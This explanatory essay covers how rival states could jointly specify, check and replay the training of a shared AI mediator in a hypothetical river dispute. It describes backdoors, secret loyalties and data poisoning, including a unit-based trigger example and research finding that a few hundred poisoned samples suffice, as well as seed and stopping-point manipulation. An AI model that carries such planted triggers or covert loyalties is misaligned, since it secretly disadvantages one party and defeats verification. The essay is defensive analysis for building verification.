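# How opposing parties can verify the training of a shared AI mediator

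## What an AI mediator is and why its training is in dispute

An AI mediator is an AI system that hears both parties to a dispute and proposes terms for settling it. Like a human mediator, it cannot impose those terms, whereas an AI arbitrator issues a binding decision. Either party can refuse a slanted proposal, but in a complicated dispute it may not notice the slant. Even a proposal that both parties reject can become the starting point for further negotiation.

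Either kind of system behaves as it does because of its training. Somebody chose the data, wrote the rules for grading the answers and ran the computers. A party that did none of this has good reason to ask whether the system favours the other side. Favouritism here means a systematic advantage to one party that the agreed rules do not justify, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A river and three actors

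Suppose that two states, A upstream and B downstream, have quarrelled for years over a shared river. They agree to let an AI mediator read confidential submissions from each government (crop plans, reservoir levels, the smallest share it could defend at home) and propose what percentage of the flow each state receives. The river carries 10 cubic kilometres a year. A mediator faithful to the agreed criteria would propose 52% for A and 48% for B, while one slightly biased toward A would propose 55% and 45%. That bias would shift 300 million cubic metres of water a year from B to A. Nobody could detect it by reading the proposal, because competent human mediators might differ by more than three percentage points.

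The third actor is the trainer, whoever runs the training. It might be a company, a university, an international body or a technical agency of one of the two states. The trainer may favour A, favour B or be indifferent, and neither government can tell which from outside. So A has to worry both that B has tampered with the mediator and that the trainer has biased it towards B, and B has the same worries about A. Evidence that satisfies one state may not reassure the other, for instance if the first state's own engineers produced it.

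### How training shapes a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training sets and that determine how it responds. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, along with whatever slant the text has. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further to fit the model for a particular job, using a much smaller set of examples or grades given to the model's answers. Pretraining is by far the more expensive stage, so someone who wants a mediator will usually fine-tune a model that another organisation has pretrained.

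Nobody can tell from reading a mediator's billions of numerical weights that it favours B, so two kinds of fault can stay hidden. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. B's engineers might train the mediator to add four points to B's share whenever a submission gives the flow in acre-feet. B would then use acre-feet in its own submission, and every test that used cubic metres would miss the backdoor. A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one principal's interests covertly while otherwise behaving normally, and it needs no fixed trigger. A mediator loyal to B might settle each doubtful point, such as a disputed gauge reading or a vague treaty clause, in B's favour wherever that looks defensible, and treat the two states evenly everywhere else.

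### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built one of the better-studied AI mediators, the Habermas Machine, to help small groups of people find common ground on political questions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it as a "caucus mediator" that communicates with each person privately before proposing something all of them might accept. They fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, an existing language model, on data from earlier rounds of the same exercise. One version reads everyone's written opinions and drafts many candidate statements. The other, a reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system applies a standard vote-counting rule to these predicted rankings to pick a winner, participants criticise it in private, and the system revises it.

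Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The researchers picked them at random, gave them instructions and offered them a bonus for each winning statement. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the machine and the humans summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly.

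The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they saw and ranked several drafts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later article on the system, reports that DeepMind has also published the questions and the data from the deliberations. This openness does not extend to the text used to pretrain Chinchilla. The article also notes that the system weighted majority and minority views in proportion at first, but tended to overweight the minority after processing the critiques. A tilt like this matters little when five strangers discuss the voting age, but a state could not ignore one that worked against it.

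The vote count is easy to check because it follows a fixed rule that anyone can read. The reward model could more easily favour one side. If it predicts one side's preferences less accurately, the result will be unfair even if the votes are counted fairly. According to the article, language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English or in other languages, and A and B may well file their submissions in different languages.

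### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Nobody had much reason to corrupt the Habermas Machine, but money is at stake in the disputes that go to the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has administered private dispute resolution since 1926. The association described its plans for an AI arbitrator in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). It developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of McKinsey, trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The system launched on 3 November 2025. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) limited its use to two-party disputes decided on documents alone, and only where both parties opt in.

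Despite its name, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator relies on a human to issue the decision. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains that the software analyses the case and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then revises. The association has extended the service to commercial cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026. On the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the association's staff have described a further step, a neutral AI that takes submissions from both sides and issues a binding decision by itself.

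It is hard to say who trained the present system. It runs on OpenAI's models, according to *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a January 2026 article in the technology magazine The Verge. Engineers from QuantumBlack and the association then built on top of those models. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive at the time, described the result as about 20 agents that each handle part of the process and all work from a handbook the team based on past cases. Some of what the association calls training may therefore have produced written instructions without changing the weights. An agreement between A and B that covered only the weights would miss the handbook, where one sentence about who bears the burden of proof could change the results in a whole class of cases.

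The parties to a case can correct the software's summaries of their claims and evidence, but they do not see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. McCormack also said that the association had let one outside academic, the law professor John Choi, test the system against a human baseline. Since March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) has offered a companion product for construction disputes, the Resolution Simulator, which lets a single party run the same reasoning on its own submissions. A party could use it to check the system for bias.

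A party learns little about the training from any of this. Someone who confirms that a summary is accurate learns that the software parsed the claim correctly, but not how it weighs that claim against the other side's. That may be enough for a dispute over late steel beams, because a human arbitrator whom both sides accept makes the final decision, but A and B have no such arbitrator.

### Where favouritism comes from

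The obvious worry is that A, B or the trainer might deliberately favour one side by secretly adding examples to the training data, skewing a grading rule or planting a backdoor.

A mediator can also inherit a bias towards one party from the starting model, even if nobody did anything wrong. If the pretraining text contained ten times as many papers by A's hydrologists as by B's, the model may treat A's way of measuring a drought as the normal one. Fine-tuning on a few thousand balanced examples might remove that bias or might only hide it.

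An outsider could also introduce the problem. An intruder might alter a file, a contractor who labels examples might take a bribe, or a lobby group might fill the public web with articles in the hope that a future training run will collect them. Both states and the trainer could then be honest and unaware of the problem.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A perfect record of the training run would expose any extra examples that B had secretly added, but it would do nothing about a bias already in the starting model that both states had agreed to use.

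### Why a good reputation does not transfer

States that choose a human mediator look at what that person has done before. That record is informative because the same person will handle the next case and has a career to lose. The American Arbitration Association also relies on reputation when it presents its AI arbitrator. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* begins its answer on fairness and trust with the association's nearly 100 years of arbitration. But that reputation belongs to an institution and its people, and the association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* acknowledges that AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability in the way a human neutral does.

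When The Verge's interviewer raised this sort of worry, McCormack asked what the alternative is, since human judges get tired, carry biases and often give no written reasons. That is a reasonable defence of AI against the average court, but it helps less in the river dispute, where the fear is that an adversary has shaped this particular mediator on purpose.

There is also some evidence that a model's record carries over poorly to the next version. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with crowdsourced jurors, describe running 99 disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers through several models with identical instructions. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same ruling as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the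 99 cases. Of the 11 rulings that changed, 10 moved in favor of the exchange, whose win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

This evidence comes from one company's caseload, and Kleros has a commercial interest in the subject. The newer version was not clearly the worse judge, because it applied a stricter and more consistent rule about who has to prove what. Whether the shift counts as favouritism depends on what the agreed rules said about the burden of proof. But a customer who had accepted Claude on the strength of version 4.7's record would have got different behaviour from 4.8. Diana Didia, the American Arbitration Association's technology chief, says in its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that operators must revalidate a system whenever the underlying model changes. She adds that many organisations cannot see which model their tools run on.

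A mediator's track record applies, at most, to one exact set of weights and instructions, so a mediator newly trained for the river dispute has none. The states could let it build one up on small disputes between other parties, but none of those would trigger a backdoor that responds only to B's phrasing.

### The five claims

Since reputation can't carry the load, each state needs evidence about this model and this training run. The starting point is a training specification, the agreed document that fixes the starting model, the data, the code, the grading rules, the random seeds and the stopping point. Each state then wants to establish five claims to its own satisfaction:

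1. The specification is acceptable. Nothing in the agreed data or grading rules tilts the division of the water.
2. The training followed it. The trainer used the agreed data, in the agreed way, from the agreed starting model.
3. Nothing else went in. No extra examples came before, during or after the agreed steps.
4. The model in use is the model that was trained. Nobody swapped the weights between the end of training and the day the mediator reads the submissions.
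5. The result does not favour one side. Whatever its history, the mediator treats A and B as the specification requires.

Claims 2 and 3 look alike, but one can be true while the other is false. A trainer could run every agreed step and then train for one more hour on examples from B. The first four claims can also all be true while the fifth is false, because training exactly as agreed doesn't remove a bias that was already in the starting model.

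Testing the mediator is not enough to establish claim 5, because there are too many possible triggers. If a trigger can be any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, of them, and no programme of tests will try more than a tiny fraction. Evidence for the other claims narrows down where a trigger could have got in.

Several of the claims depend on whether a file has changed since last month, which a cryptographic commitment can settle. A commitment is a short fingerprint, published in advance, that binds its author to a file without revealing it. To make one, the author joins the file *m* to a long random string *r* and computes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). Here *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The author publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* private. Later the author gives both to an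 inspector, who repeats the computation and checks the result against *c*. With a sound hash function, changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

The random string *r* matters most when the secret is short. If A commits to the lowest share it would accept, in whole percentages, and doesn't include *r*, B could compute about a hundred fingerprints and see which one matches. A commitment does not show that the contents are trustworthy. If the backdoor was already in the weights when the trainer published the fingerprint, the fingerprint will still match.

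### How far off verifiable neutrality is

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched possible designs for neutral systems of this kind. In its design for negotiation, each party has its own AI delegate, and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator that can take in private information without leaking it to the other side. A trusted third party would run the mediator, though cryptographic security and transparent code might replace that party where the stakes are higher. Forethought's design for arbitration sends contract disputes to AI adjudicators, which gather evidence over private channels and explain their decisions. Parties can appeal to humans, and auditors check a sample of cases.

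Forethought thinks that language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but that the full version of AI arbitration would need more verifiable fairness and neutrality than is attainable today. Forethought also expects that, even if a system really were neutral, people would need a good deal of confidence in its impartiality before they agreed to be bound by its decisions when the stakes were meaningful.

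It recommends starting with low-stakes disputes, or running an automated arbitrator alongside an ordinary one, with only the ordinary arbitrator's decision counting. A and B could try this for a season on a minor tributary. They would learn whether the mediator understands hydrology and makes sensible proposals, but the trial would not reveal a loyalty that shows only when the main river is at stake.

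## Writing the training specification together

A state that controlled a single item in the training specification, such as the starting model or the written principles, could bias the river mediator without touching the rest. A and B can share control by giving each side a veto, taking equal contributions from both, letting each side review the other's material, or having both choose in secret and reveal their choices at the same time. Different items need different procedures, and some need more than one.

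Sharing control also creates a security risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival could use cooperation to place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. If B's engineers help write the code that loads the data, B gains access to that code as well as a say in it. So each state needs to review whatever the other contributes, and both should understand every part of the training.

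### Choosing the starting model

If A alone chose the starting model, it could test fifty and pick the one that most favors upstream states. A mutual veto prevents this. The states could draw up a long list and take turns striking models until one remains. Each would strike the models that looked worst for it, so both need some idea of where bias comes from.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found some evidence that models favour their developer's country. They studied seven families of small open-weight models, comparing each base model, which had only been pretrained, with the chat version its developer made from it through further training (post-training). They described clashes between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral.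 Post-training moved six of the seven families in the direction one would expect from the developer's country, with Western models turning against China and most Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

Six out of seven is weak evidence, since seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly pro-China, and the base models may have preferences that this kind of question doesn't reveal. Still, the result gives A and B a reason to start from a base model and do the post-training themselves.

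In a larger test, newer models did not favor their developer's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, then swapped the nationalities of the two parties. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. Both American and Chinese models were slightly more willing to help someone weaken the United States or its allies than the reverse. Refusing a request is different from picking a side in a border incident, so both results can be right. But B can't assume that a model from a friendly country will favor B.

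The bias seems to depend a good deal on the dispute. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 800 pairs of prompts about violations of international law. The prompts in each pair gave the same facts but swapped the aggressor and the victim. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity or defend one side. Another model then scored each of the 5,600 resulting pairs of answers from 0 to 15 by how unevenly it treated the two countries. All seven models were less even-handed with real rivals than with fictional or uncontested pairs of countries. China–Taiwan averaged 5.3 and Greece–Turkey 3.1. The lower score is mildly encouraging for two states whose river gets little international press. Two Qwen 3.5 models had the largest gaps between rivals and the comparison pairs, and did especially badly when China was involved. They often rejected a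 scenario's premise for one country and accepted it for the other.

A mediator can also favor one side by refusing to discuss a topic. If it won't discuss the villages A flooded to build its dam, it helps A without saying anything false. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others almost never did. The gap narrowed on less sensitive topics, which points to government rules as a likely cause, although the study can't prove it. Both states would be sensible to exclude models from A, B and any other state with a stake in the river, then test the remaining ones on cases like their own.

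### The language of the submissions

A and B may agree on a model and still get different treatment because they write in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three widely used models to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten favouring each side, in 112 languages, and repeated each question ten times. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to +100 (full agreement with the Russian side), the answers averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The average leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but a party writing in Russian would have received answers noticeably more sympathetic to the Russian case than a party writing in Ukrainian.

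*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had already reported differences of this kind in how models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The direction of the differences isn't always so predictable. Martorell and colleagues tested models in eight languages and found large differences within each model, but the pattern varied from model to model, and the differences mostly cancelled out across models. This doesn't help A and B, because they will use only one model.

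The specification could require the mediator to read every submission in both languages and produce a proposal from each version. If the two proposals differed by more than, say, half a percentage point, human translators would look for the cause. Translating everything into English would be simpler, but it would give some power to whoever supplies the translation software and would not remove any slant in the English text.

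### Adapting a model or training one from scratch

If every existing model has a slant, A and B might prefer to train their own from scratch so that they control every document that goes in. But under a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) needs about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. One person reading without sleep would take about 1,500 years to read that much, and today's leading models use far more. In practice, the states would have to take most of the text from the public web, so their model would pick up the slant too.

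Governments already shape that text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for passages that match articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total, and the share was far higher among documents that mention political leaders. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a filter that removed those sites would miss most of the material. They also gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

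This seems to conflict with Bladon and Bent's conclusion that the bias comes from post-training. Most likely, either stage can produce it. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles could influence it unusually strongly. Waight and colleagues also say they can't tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

Adapting an existing base model is therefore the better choice for most pairs of states. It costs much less, and the new material is only a few thousand or tens of thousands of examples, which people can read. The states should also prefer a model released before their negotiations began, because its developer could not have built in a backdoor specifically for this mediator, although the model could still have a general slant. Training from scratch makes sense only if both states distrust every available developer and can afford to assemble and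 screen the text.

### Reviewing each other's data

Splitting the fine-tuning data equally, with 5,000 examples from A and 5,000 from B, seems fair and limits how far either state can shift the model's general tone. It does very little to stop either state from planting a backdoor, because a backdoor needs so few examples.

The best evidence for this comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack worked as well on the largest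 models as on the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

Fine-tuning worked the same way. Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

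Spot checks are not enough. Suppose B hides 250 bad examples among 100,000 and A reads 1,000 at random. A would see two or three of them on average, but has about an 8% chance of seeing none. In a pretraining set of 260 million documents, A could read 100,000 and still have a 91% chance of missing all 250. A might also read a bad example without recognising it. Gibberish is obvious, but a tidy hydrological report that uses acre-feet and ends with a generous share for B looks like any other report.

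The figure of 250 should be treated with caution. Producing gibberish is about the simplest backdoor, and nobody knows whether "add four points to B's share" would take more examples or fewer. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive the full post-training that companies give their models. It is safest for A and B to assume that a few hundred examples might be enough to plant a backdoor.

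That leads to a stricter rule, under which each state reads everything the other contributes and can strike any example without giving a reason. With 10,000 one-page examples, 20 reviewers reading 50 a day would finish in two working weeks. The states can also remove many possible triggers without finding them. If a program converts every unit, date and place name to a standard form, both in the training data and in later submissions, a unit such as acre-feet can't act as a trigger because it never reaches the mediator. The states can also include each case in the training data twice, with their names swapped in the second copy, so that neither name is associated with better outcomes. Automated screening for planted examples can supplement the human readers.

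### Choosing the graders

Post-training usually involves graders, which are people or models that score the mediator's answers. A state that supplied all the graders could reward its own view of the dispute thousands of times without adding any examples to the training data. It would help for each state to supply an equal number of graders and for one person from A and one from B to grade every answer. A third grader, from a country both states accept, would settle cases where the two grades differ widely. Graders should not see the states' names, though a hydrologist will often guess which state is upstream.

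If a reward model is then trained to imitate these graders, the specification should require the model to predict both states' graders about equally well. Otherwise the model could favour one side, as the Habermas Machine's reward model might.

A language model used as a grader needs the same scrutiny as the starting model. Abboud and colleagues checked theirs by hiding the country names, which barely changed its scores, and by comparing it with a second grader from another developer. The second grader gave consistently higher bias scores but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. If the specification says that a mediator passes with a score below 3, it should also name the grader, because a different grader could fail the same mediator.

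### Drawing the random seed

Training uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data, and a program generates all of them from a starting number called the seed. Even if every training document is clean, a trainer could favour one party by choosing the seed. Suppose that changing the seed alone makes the mediator's proposal vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A trainer who secretly tried 1,000 seeds and kept the best one for A could expect a proposal about 3.2 standard deviations better for A than the average. That is 1.6 percentage points, or 160 million cubic metres of water a year.

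A and B can prevent this by drawing the seed together. Take a seed between 0 and 999 to keep the numbers small:

1. A secretly picks 417 and B secretly picks 838, both at random.
2. Each publishes a commitment to its number.
3. Once both commitments are public, each reveals its number and the random string that went into the fingerprint, and the other checks that they match.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last three digits. 417 + 838 = 1255, so the seed is 255.

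Neither state can steer the seed if the other picks its number at random. If B's number is 838, for example, the seed takes every value from 0 to 999 exactly once as A's number runs from 0 to 999. The same is true for any other number B picks, so a random choice by A makes every seed equally likely. The same argument applies with the roles reversed. Without the commitments, B could wait to hear A's 417 and then choose its own number to get any seed it liked, such as 590 to get a seed of 7. A real draw would use numbers about 77 digits long, so that nobody could work out a seed's effects in advance. Each state would also put its own name in the file it commits to, so that the other couldn't copy its fingerprint.

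The party that reveals second still has an advantage. If A reveals first, B learns the seed before A does and can refuse to reveal its own number if it dislikes the result. If 10% of seeds would suit B and each refusal leads to a new draw, being able to refuse once raises B's chance of getting such a seed from 10% to 19%, and unlimited refusals raise it to near certainty. Counting the missing number as zero doesn't fix this, because B can still choose between two seeds. Cryptographers have proved that two parties exchanging messages can't remove this advantage completely, but the states can make it useless in other ways. Each could leave a sealed copy of its number with a third country, which opens it if the owner refuses, or the agreement could treat a refusal as withdrawing from the mediation.

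The seed also has to be drawn last. If B could still edit its data after learning the seed, it could try 1,000 versions that differ only by a comma and keep the one whose result it liked best, which would have the same effect as choosing the seed.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Cryptography has a long-running example of one party supplying the random numbers alone. In 2000 the American standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and secure much of the web. A seed determined part of each equation. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that it gave no explanation for them.

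Anyone could confirm that the published hash function turned the seed into the published curve, but nobody could tell why the agency had picked that seed. It might have tried an enormous number of seeds and kept one whose curve had a weakness only it knew about. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) describes the situation as a game in which a central authority, "Jerry", can choose any curve that meets the public's test of acceptability. The suspicion was reasonable because, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the same agency had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

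People in the field said that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgotten it. The security engineer Steve Weis filed a public-records request, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had no documents on the subject, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find the answer. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998, not from a joke sentence. Valsorda, the cryptographer who had offered a prize for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

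He also worked out how much room the agency could have had to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or about 2²⁶. Even if the agency had been free to choose any second and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about 2³⁰ options. The attack that critics had described needed around 2⁷⁰ options. The procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why half are missing, but the allowance of 16 candidates covers this discrepancy.

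The seeds were almost certainly harmless, but people suspected them for years anyway. Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, but that the speculation still damaged confidence in sound systems. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) also says that doubt wears away trust. Most web users had no quarrel with the NSA, but B has one with A and would have no reason to be so patient about an unexplained number in the mediator's training.

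Drawing the seed jointly avoids arguments over how it was chosen, provided both states keep a signed record of the draw. Taking the seed from a famous constant such as π, as the designers of the rival Brainpool curves did in 2005, would also make it look less suspicious. But somebody would still have to propose the constant, the digits and the conversion method, and each choice adds some room to cheat.

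### Fixing the order and the stopping point

The jointly drawn seed can also determine the order of the training data. A trainer who chose the order could put the examples that favour B last, so that no later training would weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues found that the way they mixed poisoned and clean batches affected how quickly backdoors faded, so the order can matter even when the data stays the same.

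Training produces a slightly different model at every step, so a trainer who decides when to stop can keep whichever saved version suits them best. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of steps in advance. If that risks stopping too early or too late, the states can instead agree on a rule, such as stopping once a test score has not improved for 500 steps. Each state would write half the test questions, and a commitment would prevent either state from changing them later.

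### Agreeing on the principles

All these procedures assume that A and B know what they want the mediator to do. The written principles must specify how much weight it should give to a century of irrigation, a growing population or a dry year. If one state wrote them alone, it could bias the mediator in its own favor without a backdoor.

In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to the rules with the broadest support. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as capable.

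The method worked partly because it could drop whatever divided people. The final text left out proposals that put the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse. A and B can't leave out the divisive questions, because those are the ones they need the mediator for. Anthropic's staff also merged and reworded the proposals. Neither state would let the other do that alone, so both would have to approve every sentence of a joint text.

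Writing the specification together may largely just move the dispute from the water to the principles. Both governments can work out roughly how many cubic metres of water each sentence would gain or lose them, so A is likely to insist on historic use and B on population, and they may argue as bitterly as they did about the water itself.

But an argument over a text is easier to settle than a suspicion about hidden weights. In 2026, DiGiovanni wrote *A high-level model of AI bargaining* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. The paper lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things that advanced AIs might bargain over. It also suggests that an AI could commit itself in part by having strong norms of impartiality in a specification that others can audit. Governments could bargain over a specification too, though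 they couldn't bargain over a bias they didn't know about. For example, A could accept that population comes first in a drought if B accepts that historic use comes first in a normal year.

The comparison is limited because DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information, while A and B distrust each other's promises and hide the smallest share they would accept. Their talks may well fail, but the states would at least find that out before paying for the training.

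A greater danger is that the two governments agree too easily on vague wording. Both could sign a sentence that calls for "equitable and reasonable" use of the river, the standard in the 1997 United Nations convention on shared watercourses, which lists the relevant factors without ranking them. A mediator trained on such a sentence would get its actual priorities from the starting model, the examples and the graders. To guard against this, A and B could attach a few hundred invented river disputes to the principles and agree on a range of acceptable answers for each. Any case they can't agree on would reveal a disagreement that the wording had hidden, which they could then negotiate.

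## Re-running and spot-checking the agreed training

Once A and B have signed the training specification, each needs evidence that the trainer followed it and added nothing. The obvious check is to run the training again and see whether it produces the same model.

Rivals can rarely re-run or spot-check the training of each other's AI systems, because the code, data and weights are secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider letting an inspector re-run part of another country's declared work. They conclude that this would require a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, which they think would be hard to achieve. A shared mediator is easier to check because A and B wrote the specification together, so both can hold every file and repeat the run on their own computers. A state that wanted to keep some of its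 training examples secret would need a cryptographic proof or a jointly guarded site instead.

### Repeating the whole run

A full replay of the river mediator's training would go like this:

1. The trainer, A and B each load the starting model, the data and the code, and check every file against the fingerprints in the specification.
2. Each runs the training from the first step to the last with the agreed seed, saving fingerprints of the model's state along the way.
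3. Each publishes a commitment to the fingerprint of its final weights. They reveal the fingerprints only when all three commitments are public.

The commitments stop anyone from copying another party's fingerprint instead of re-running the training. If A's fingerprint matches the trainer's, A knows from its own run that the agreed training produces exactly these weights. One extra example from B would almost certainly have changed at least one weight, and therefore the fingerprint.

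Re-running all of a mediator's fine-tuning takes little computing time. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics chip at about 3.5 seconds per training step. At that speed, one pass through the states' 10,000 examples, in batches of 32, would take 313 steps, or 18 minutes. A and B's run would probably need more computing, because Xia and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the states would probably want a larger model and several passes. But even a run that took a thousand times as much computing would need less than two weeks of one chip's time. Two governments can afford that, so they have little reason to settle for a partial check.

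A human grader may score the same answer differently a second time, so the training record has to include the grades as data. If the mediator writes answers during training for the graders to score, each state can regenerate those answers, provided that the same model with the same seed always writes the same text.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Ordinary training would fail this test even if everyone were honest. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum across thousands of parallel calculations and combines their results in an order that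 depends on the chip and the software.

These differences can grow enormously during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. So A can't verify the training just by checking whether the final model is close to its own. An honest trainer's weights might be far from A's, and a dishonest trainer could blame the gap on rounding.

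*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn removed the differences between machines. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step, so the software makes them all do it the same way. It also sets numbers extremely close to zero to exactly zero, because some chips do that anyway.

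The specification has to fix the random number generator as well as the seed, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from one seed. Otherwise, A and B could draw the seed 255 together and still shuffle the data differently. Gensyn's generator computes the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the result doesn't depend on how the machines divide the work.

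With these changes, Donaghy and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They released the data, a fingerprint for each of the 80,957 steps and the full state after every hundredth step. Anyone can recompute a step on ordinary consumer hardware and should get exactly the same bits. But training ran about five times slower than with standard software. At the speeds they report, one of their 48 chips would take nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

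A and B could save money by buying the same chips and installing the same software. On matching machines, Xia and colleagues found that repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. They replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. The large Chinese developer DeepSeek also made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The same paper explains that a model's answers can change with the number of requests a chip is handling at once. Preventing this reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, and A and B would have to accept that slowdown if the mediator writes answers during training.

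Matching machines share any hidden fault. If the chip maker or a software supplier had tampered with the arithmetic, A and B would both reproduce the tampering, and their results would still match. Using chips from different makers would be safer, and fine-tuning takes little enough computation that A and B could accept the slower software. They would still have to trust that software, and Gensyn's library is proprietary. Each state could instead write its own version from one public set of rules about ordering and rounding. A mistake or a trick in either version would then usually cause a mismatch.

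### Settling a disagreement

Suppose A's replay matches the trainer's weights and B's does not. B may have discovered tampering by A and the trainer, made a mistake, or lied to get rid of a mediator it dislikes. A third full run by a neutral country could settle the dispute, but another method takes much less computation.

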